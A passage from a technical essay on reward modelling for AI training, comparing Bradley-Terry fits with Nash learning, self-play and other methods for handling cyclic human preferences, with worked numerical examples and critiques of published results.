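Xiao and colleagues defend the usual method on the grounds that developers rarely pay two people to label the same pair. They assume that exactly one person compares each pair of outputs for a prompt, though the labels may come from different people and may form a cycle. They prove that under this assumption, if one output beats all the others, the fit puts it first, and if the labels form a complete ranking, the fit reproduces it.

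This follows from the Borda theorem. With one label per pair, the recorded probability of winning is always 0 or 1, so an output's Borda count is the share of its opponents that it beat. An output that beat them all has the highest possible count. (It has no finite score unless the fit includes a penalty on extreme scores, but the theorem covers that case too.)

However, "majority" here means the single label that the developer happened to collect. If the three outputs have log odds of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2, and a randomly chosen person labels each pair independently, the possible results are:

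| Labels collected | Probability |
|---|---|
| A beats both of the others | 29 percent |
| B beats both of the others | 35 percent |
| C beats both of the others | 12 percent |
| The labels form a cycle | 24 percent |

The fit agrees with the labels in every case, but it is more likely to rank B first than A, even though most people prefer A to each alternative. If the labels form a cycle, all three outputs get the same score. The theorem shows that a reward model can agree with its training labels, which is different from agreeing with the majority of users.

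The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A real reward model learns one function for all prompts. If many similar prompts have similar outputs, the model effectively averages their labels. The averages then approach the underlying probabilities, and the reversal can return.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement "largely incidental" because it comes from saving money on labels. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they propose replacing those labels with a single one for the majority's choice. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, ranking outputs by how many others they beat by majority. In the example, A has two such wins, B has one and C has none, so the ranking is A, B, C.

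This change corrects the reversal, but it needs a lot of data. Only 52.5 percent of people choose A over B, so the lead reaches two standard errors only after about 1,600 labels for that pair. The change also discards the size of each majority. If the choices came from people with equally spaced utilities, it would replace the option with the highest average utility with one that has a lower average.

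### Does only the order of the scores matter?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, offer a different defence. Developers use a reward model to find good outputs, so its scores only need to put the outputs in the right order, not predict the exact probability of each choice. They show that BTL reward models can do this under the paper's assumptions. The same reasoning justifies using ordinary classifiers, which they compared with BTL in more than 12,000 training runs.

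The assumptions are those of the random utility model behind BTL, with an annotator's personal bias as the random part of each output's score. The annotators' pooled choices therefore follow BTL exactly.

A BTL fit can still order the options correctly under weaker assumptions. If choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and A usually beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every other option. This gives A a higher Borda count, so a BTL fit with equal numbers of comparisons ranks A above B. For example, using a logistic curve when the true noise is normal doesn't change the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider the case where people's deviations from each option's average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every option. They prove that the fit then ranks the options by average utility, apart from some unusual distributions.

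In the reversal example, strong stochastic transitivity fails because A beats C only 55 percent of the time, but B beats C 73 percent of the time. The fit gets the order wrong, so it fails even when only the order matters. A classifier that predicts from a single output whether it won would make the same mistake, because with equal numbers of comparisons an output's chance of winning is its Borda count.

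Even when a reward model ranks outputs correctly, the sizes of the gaps between their scores can matter. A developer who generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score needs only the order. But the usual training method balances the average score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the gaps affect the result. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two outputs, and the penalty weight is 0.5. If the reward model scores the better output 0.2 higher, the trained model writes it about 1.5 times as often as the worse one. If the gap is 2, it writes the better output about 55 times as often.

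### The closest BTL model to the data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons without assuming that true scores exist. They show that fitting BTL is equivalent to finding the BTL model whose probabilities are closest to the actual ones. The fit minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears. This divergence measures how much worse the model predicts choices than the true probabilities would. Unlike Xing's approximation, this result holds however large the log odds are.

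Pukdee and colleagues also point out that developers can produce data that always fits BTL by using separate generators for good and bad outputs. If the winning and losing outputs for a prompt come from two independent sources, BTL holds exactly, and an output's strength is its probability under the winning source divided by its probability under the losing one.

For example, suppose a strong AI model writes every winner and a weak one writes every loser.

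| Output | Probability from the strong model | Probability from the weak model | BTL strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A beats B with probability proportional to 0.5 × 0.3, and B beats A with probability proportional to 0.3 × 0.2, so the odds are 2.5 to 1, as BTL requires. But nobody has compared the outputs, so a perfect fit to such data is no evidence about whether human preferences follow BTL. The strengths measure how typical each output is of the strong model, which is useful only if the strong model tends to write what people want.

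This analysis makes the weakest assumptions of the three, but it also guarantees the least. If BTL can represent the probabilities, the fit recovers them for every pair that people compare. No BTL model can represent the log odds in the reversal example, and the closest one ranks B first when people compare all pairs equally often. A fit that is close to the data on average can still put a particular pair in the wrong order.

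### Choices that are almost certain

Small errors can also have large effects when some choices are nearly certain. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) studies how the predicted probability for one pair depends on the probabilities for two others. BTL multiplies the odds for those two pairs to get the odds for the third, so a tiny change in a probability close to 1 can greatly change the predicted odds.

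Suppose people choose A over C 99 percent of the time and C over B 2 percent of the time, and nobody compares A with B. BTL then predicts that they will choose A over B 67 percent of the time. The next table shows how this prediction changes if a reward model learns a slightly different probability for A over C.

| Learned probability of A over C | Odds of A over C | Predicted probability of A over B |
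|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 49 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9900 | 99 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.995 |

Errors of about one percentage point turn a moderate preference into either indifference or near certainty. (Xu and Kankanhalli give 0.96 for the last prediction, but their formula gives 0.995.) They prove that this problem affects any model in which a smooth, increasing function turns score differences into probabilities that approach 0 and 1, including Thurstone's.

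These errors can occur even if BTL is true, because the data may not determine extreme probabilities precisely. If A beats C in 99 of 100 comparisons, one more loss would lower the prediction for A over B from 67 to 50 percent, and one fewer loss would leave A with no finite score. A few direct comparisons of A with B would show whether the prediction is badly wrong, but a reward model also has to score outputs that nobody has compared.

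## What can be optimised when no single score fits?

When preferences form a cycle, there is no best answer to train an AI model towards. Suppose people choose answer A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. If the model always gives the same answer, most people would prefer one of the others. If people compare all pairs equally often, a BTL fit gives the three answers the same score, but in a finite dataset a few chance choices decide which answer scores highest.

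Several research groups have therefore stopped looking for a single best answer and instead look for the best probability distribution over answers.

### A game between two copies of the model

In a game between two copies of an AI model, both answer the same prompt, and the copy whose answer a person prefers wins. A copy's strategy is the probability with which it gives each answer. The goal is a strategy that no rival strategy beats more than half the time.

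John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a strategy exists if the copies can randomise. If both copies use it, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. A player who always plays rock loses every time to a rival who always plays paper. If the player instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, that rival wins 62.5 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If the player chooses each option with probability one third, every rival wins exactly half the time.

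The three answers work the same way. Against an even mixture of the three, answer A is compared with itself, B and C equally often, so it wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 of the time. The same is true of B and C.

The probabilities are less obvious when the majorities in the cycle differ in size. Suppose 40 percent of people rank the answers A, B, C, 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. People then choose A over B 65 percent of the time, B over C 75 percent of the time, and C over A 60 percent of the time.

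Let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving answers A, B and C. A beats B with probability 0.5 + 0.15 and C with probability 0.5 − 0.10, so it breaks even against the mixture if 0.15b = 0.10c. B breaks even if 0.25c = 0.15a. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and c is 0.3.

In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B beats C by the widest margin, so A, which beats B, must be the most common answer in the mixture to stop a rival from winning with B.

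A BTL fit would rank B first, because B has the highest Borda count at 0.55, compared with 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. But B has the lowest probability of the three answers in the equilibrium, and a model that always gave B would lose 65 percent of the time to one that always gave A.

### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had the same idea decades earlier. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. In an election, the equilibrium probabilities form a maximal lottery, a lottery over candidates that no other lottery beats on average in a majority vote. Fishburn also defended cyclic preferences in individuals, and he used lotteries in both settings to restore a best choice where no single option is best.

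Maximal lotteries have properties that matter for AI training. If one candidate beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks that candidate. If two groups of voters produce the same lottery, so does the combined group, which helps when developers merge datasets.

Duplicates don't distort the result either. If the unequal cycle also contained a reworded copy of C, the two versions would share C's 30 percent, and A's and B's shares would stay the same. B's lead over A in Borda counts, however, would grow from 0.55 against 0.525 to 0.62 against 0.48. This matters for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

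### Nash learning and self-play

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the first version of this approach to learning from comparisons. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues adapted it to language models.

1. Developers train a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first.
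2. The language model writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The predicted probability that the language model's answer wins is its reward.
3. Training makes answers with a high reward more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The opponent then changes too, and the process repeats.

The preference model estimates each pair separately. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions don't depend on how often people compared each pair, but the ranking from a BTL fit can depend on this.

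The choice of opponent affects whether training settles. If the model always plays against its latest version, it can cycle from A to C to B and back to A. In many older methods, only the average of all versions approaches the equilibrium, so developers would have to store many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the current model and the starting model as the opponent. They prove that, in an idealised setting without a neural network, the latest version then approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty.

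Swamy and colleagues showed that a single model can play against itself, because the game is symmetric and two copies that start out the same receive the same updates. In their practical version, called self-play preference optimisation, the model's latest output is compared with a stored set of recent outputs, typically 10 to 100, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. An output's reward therefore changes during training. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the reward for rock falls as paper becomes more common.

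They tested this on artificial preferences, without human judges or language models. In one experiment, they combined three simulated populations whose preferences formed a cycle over three options. Self-play came very close to the exact equilibrium, while training with a BTL reward model usually ended with a single option.

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane, and each final position lost to positions slightly further round a circle. The robot went round the circle repeatedly during training. Its average behaviour over training matched the expected equilibrium, but this doesn't show that any single version of the robot randomised. The practical algorithm also keeps only the version that performs best on validation data, which could discard the mixture.

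Self-play did less well when Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preferences at random, matching the reward model on some control tasks but doing noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out such errors across many comparisons, but their version of self-play had no learned model to do this.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of online posts, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Their best version beat a model trained with a reward model in the usual way in 59.8 percent of comparisons. It was trained against a mixture of the current model and the starting model, with a weight of one eighth on the starting model. The version trained by pure self-play won 48.9 percent, and the version trained only against the starting model won 14.8 percent. Since 59.8 percent is the best of several settings, it probably overstates the advantage. Munos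 and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that either approach is better, partly because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

### Win rates and log odds

A developer can also drop the BTL formula without looking for an equilibrium. Identity preference optimisation, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, maximises the probability of beating a fixed opponent, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is called "identity" because it uses this probability unchanged rather than converting it to log odds.

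Maximising the win rate can give a different result from maximising the average score, even when BTL is exactly true. Suppose one model's answers score 10 in 40 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, while another model's answers always score 3. The first model has the higher average score, 4 against 3, but the second wins about 57 percent of comparisons between them, because it nearly always beats the answers that score 0, and a loss to the others counts the same however large the gap in scores.

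Against a fixed opponent, each answer still has a single score, its win rate. In the unequal cycle, if the opponent gives all three answers equally often, B has the highest win rate. As the penalty shrinks, the model therefore ends up giving only B, as it would with a BTL reward model. Munos and colleagues note that a later version, in which the opponent is the current model, approximates the Nash equilibrium.

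Zhang and colleagues combined their General Preference Model with a training method called General Preference Optimisation, which maximises the average log odds of winning instead of the average probability. Log odds give more weight to near-certain wins. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41 to the log odds, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.40.

At each step of the method, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and training raises the probability of those with high average log odds of beating the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the language model's successive versions approaches the equilibrium of the game whose payoff is the log odds. If the preference model is a BTL model, an answer's average log odds are its score minus the average score, so the method reduces to training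 on an ordinary reward.

They tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judged the trained model's answers against its own. The table shows the results after three rounds. The adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Source of the training signal | Win rate, percent | Adjusted win rate, percent | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.3 | 23.1 | 1,959 |
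| BTL, 2 billion parameters | 44.2 | 42.2 | 2,151 |
| General Preference Model, 2 billion | 48.3 | 37.7 | 2,582 |
| BTL, 8 billion parameters | 38.6 | 40.4 | 1,969 |
| General Preference Model, 8 billion | 41.5 | 39.0 | 3,249 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rate, where the General Preference Model leads BTL by 3 to 4 points. But its answers are much longer, and the model falls behind BTL at both sizes once the win rate is corrected for length. At least part of its advantage therefore seems to come from length, and people may not rate long answers as highly as the AI judge does.

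### Two proposals from 2026

Huang and colleagues, whose preference model adds a score to a cyclic term, vary the weight of the two parts during training. In round t, the model trains on

(1 + 1/√t) × score part + (1 − 1/√t) × cyclic part.

The idea is to establish general quality first and introduce the cycles later. The opponent is the current model, as in other self-play methods.

In their main comparison, which used a preference model with 2 billion parameters, this schedule had a win rate of 46.8 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Self-play reached 40.9 percent with a BTL model and 42.1 percent with the General Preference Model. On AlpacaEval, the schedule raised the adjusted win rate with their own preference model by 1.75 points, to 44.75 percent. With a larger language model, the best result was 52.20 percent, compared with 48.79 percent for BTL. GPT models judged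 all these tests, although Huang and colleagues also report how well such judges agree with people.

The weights make it hard to attribute these gains to cyclic preferences. The score part has a weight of 2 and the cyclic part 0 in the first round, changing to 1.58 and 0.42 by the third. The language model therefore never trained on the full set of preferences, in which both parts count equally, and the extra weight on the score part may explain the improvement.

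Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, replace the game with repeated revision. The process begins with an answer from the starting model. Each round then replaces the current answer with a new one, drawn with probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^U, where U measures how strongly people prefer the new answer to the current one. After enough rounds, the probabilities of the answers stop changing, and the trained model should use these probabilities.

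If U is the log odds, e^U is simply the odds. In the unequal cycle, suppose the starting model gives each answer equally often. If the current answer is A, the weights are 1 for keeping A, 0.54 for B and 1.5 for C. Starting from all three answers and repeating the process gives these percentages:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 37.8 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 37.4 | 35.5 | 27.1 |
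| Final | 36.7 | 35.5 | 27.8 |

B leads after one round, as it would in a BTL fit, but A leads from the second round on. The final probabilities are more even than the game's 50, 20 and 30 percent because every draw also depends on the starting model.

Koriyama and Liang prove that this pattern holds generally when the cyclic part is small. The first round is then close to ordinary training on a reward, where each answer's reward is its average U against the starting model's answers. The second round adds most of the effect of the cyclic part, and later rounds change little. The same holds for a version of Nash learning, so all three approaches give similar results. The cyclic part was small in Xing's analysis of votes on language models. If it is also small for preferences between single answers, replacing BTL with one of these methods would change the trained model only slightly.

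Koriyama and Liang also question whether the training objective should be a game. They consider Nash learning too pessimistic because it prepares the model for the rival most likely to beat it. A person using a chatbot usually sees one answer, and no rival is chosen to beat it.

### When does the equilibrium mix answers?

Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties and with a negligible penalty for leaving the starting model, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, even if other answers form a cycle. A model that always gives the Condorcet winner can't lose to any rival more than half the time. If there is no Condorcet winner, every answer loses to some other, so the model has to randomise.

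In one example, answers 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, but answer 4 beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The equilibrium always gives answer 4, however narrow those majorities are.

When the equilibrium mixes answers, it uses at least three. With only two, one would beat the other, so the model would do better by dropping the loser. But the equilibrium needn't use every answer in a cycle. In another of their examples, answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. The equilibrium gives each of the first three a third of the time and never gives the fourth, which would win only four ninths of the time against that mixture.

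Liu and colleagues expect mixtures to be common because a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three labellers and n answers, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it. Like their theorem on cycles, this result applies to a small fixed panel, not to a large population.

In practice, the penalty also keeps some variety in the answers, both in training on a BTL reward and in Nash learning, so variety alone doesn't show that a model has learned a cycle.

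### Is randomising a fair compromise?

If a cycle comes from disagreement among people, a mixture of answers can be defended as fair. In Condorcet's example with three equal groups, always giving the same answer leaves one group with its last choice every time, while an even mixture gives each group its favourite a third of the time. Swamy and colleagues argue that randomising avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy. Munos and colleagues add that the mixture changes gradually when group sizes change slightly, whereas a model trained on a reward can switch entirely to another answer.

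The equilibrium offers this protection only when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with five labellers, two of whom rank three answers X, Y, Z while the other three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats both X and Y by three to two, so the equilibrium always gives Z, the last choice of 40 percent of the labellers. A BTL fit would favour X, a compromise that everyone ranks first or second, but Liu and colleagues consider the majority's choice the better outcome.

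The same problem arises with two answers. Swamy and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a population split evenly between two options, where a reward model may choose one by accident. But in an exact tie every mixture is an equilibrium, including always giving the same answer. If 51 percent of people prefer one option, the equilibrium is to always choose it, which gives the other 49 percent nothing. An answer's share can also change suddenly when a cycle breaks. If A's narrow lead over B disappears and B already beats C, B becomes the Condorcet winner, and A's share can drop from about half to zero.

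Even in a cycle, the mixture needn't reflect the sizes of the groups. Suppose 45 percent of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 45 percent rank them B, C, A, and 10 percent rank them C, A, B. The equilibrium gives A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each. The first two groups are equally large, but the first gets its favourite 80 percent of the time, while the second gets its favourite only 10 percent of the time and its last choice 80 percent. Always giving B would leave only the smallest group with its last choice. Pairwise choices don't generally reveal how many people rank each answer first, so a method that uses only these choices can't give each answer in proportion to the number of people who favour it.

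Randomising is easiest to justify when everyone must share one result. A household has to agree on whether the window is open, so taking turns is reasonable. Chatbot users receive separate answers, so in Condorcet's example a personalised model could give everyone their favourite every time. Under a randomised policy, a user who prefers A but receives B gains nothing from somebody else receiving C, and may also get conflicting advice by asking the same question twice.

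Personalised answers require information that developers often lack, so Nash learning may be a reasonable fallback when comparisons are anonymous. It also did well in the worst-case analysis by Gölz and colleagues, but that result concerns average utility and doesn't depend on the answers being random. A chatbot can also ask what the user cares about, or offer two or three answers, explain the advantages of each, and let the user choose.

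### When the cycle is a mistake

The equilibrium depends only on the choice probabilities, so a mistake that annotators share affects it in the same way as a disagreement between them. Suppose annotators compare three answers about a medicine. A is short and gives the right dose, B is longer and slightly wrong, and C is very detailed but gives a dangerous dose. When two answers are similar in length, annotators usually notice which is more accurate, so they choose A over B and B over C two thirds of the time. But when they compare C with A, C's extra detail impresses them, and they choose it two thirds of the time.

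The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, including the dangerous one. More comparisons and longer training would only bring the model closer to this mixture. A BTL fit would be no better, because all three answers have the same Borda count. The annotators' choices alone don't show that A is the right answer.

Developers rarely know whether a cycle is a mistake, which is one argument for using a mixture as a hedge. A mixture spreads errors across users, which may be preferable when a single error would affect everyone, but it doesn't make the average answer more accurate. If each of three answers is equally likely to be the correct one, giving each a third of the time is right no more often than always giving the same one.

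A more promising approach is to improve the comparisons before training on them. Developers could ask about accuracy and detail separately, have a pharmacist check the dose, or show all three answers together so that annotators can see what differs. These changes don't always remove the inconsistency, as Feng and colleagues found when they gave an AI judge fixed criteria. Someone also has to choose the criteria, and for questions of taste or politics that choice can decide the result.

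Developers could also give annotators more time, show them their own cycles and ask whether they want to change anything, since people in MacCrimmon's study tended to revise their cycles when shown them. An annotator who notices the dangerous dose on a second look would presumably withdraw the vote for C. Discussion might also remove some cycles that come from disagreement, because Black's argument against majority cycles may apply if people come to see their dispute as about one thing, such as length.

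Deliberation has its own biases. A group may follow its most confident member, and annotators who feel pressed to be consistent may change whichever answer is easiest to change. Deliberation also costs far more than collecting quick clicks, so developers could reserve it for cycles where a wrong answer would do harm. Some cycles may survive careful thought, as Fishburn expected for flats that each beat the next on two attributes out of three. He would accept a lottery between them, but a chatbot could instead explain how the flats differ and leave the choice to the person who will live there.
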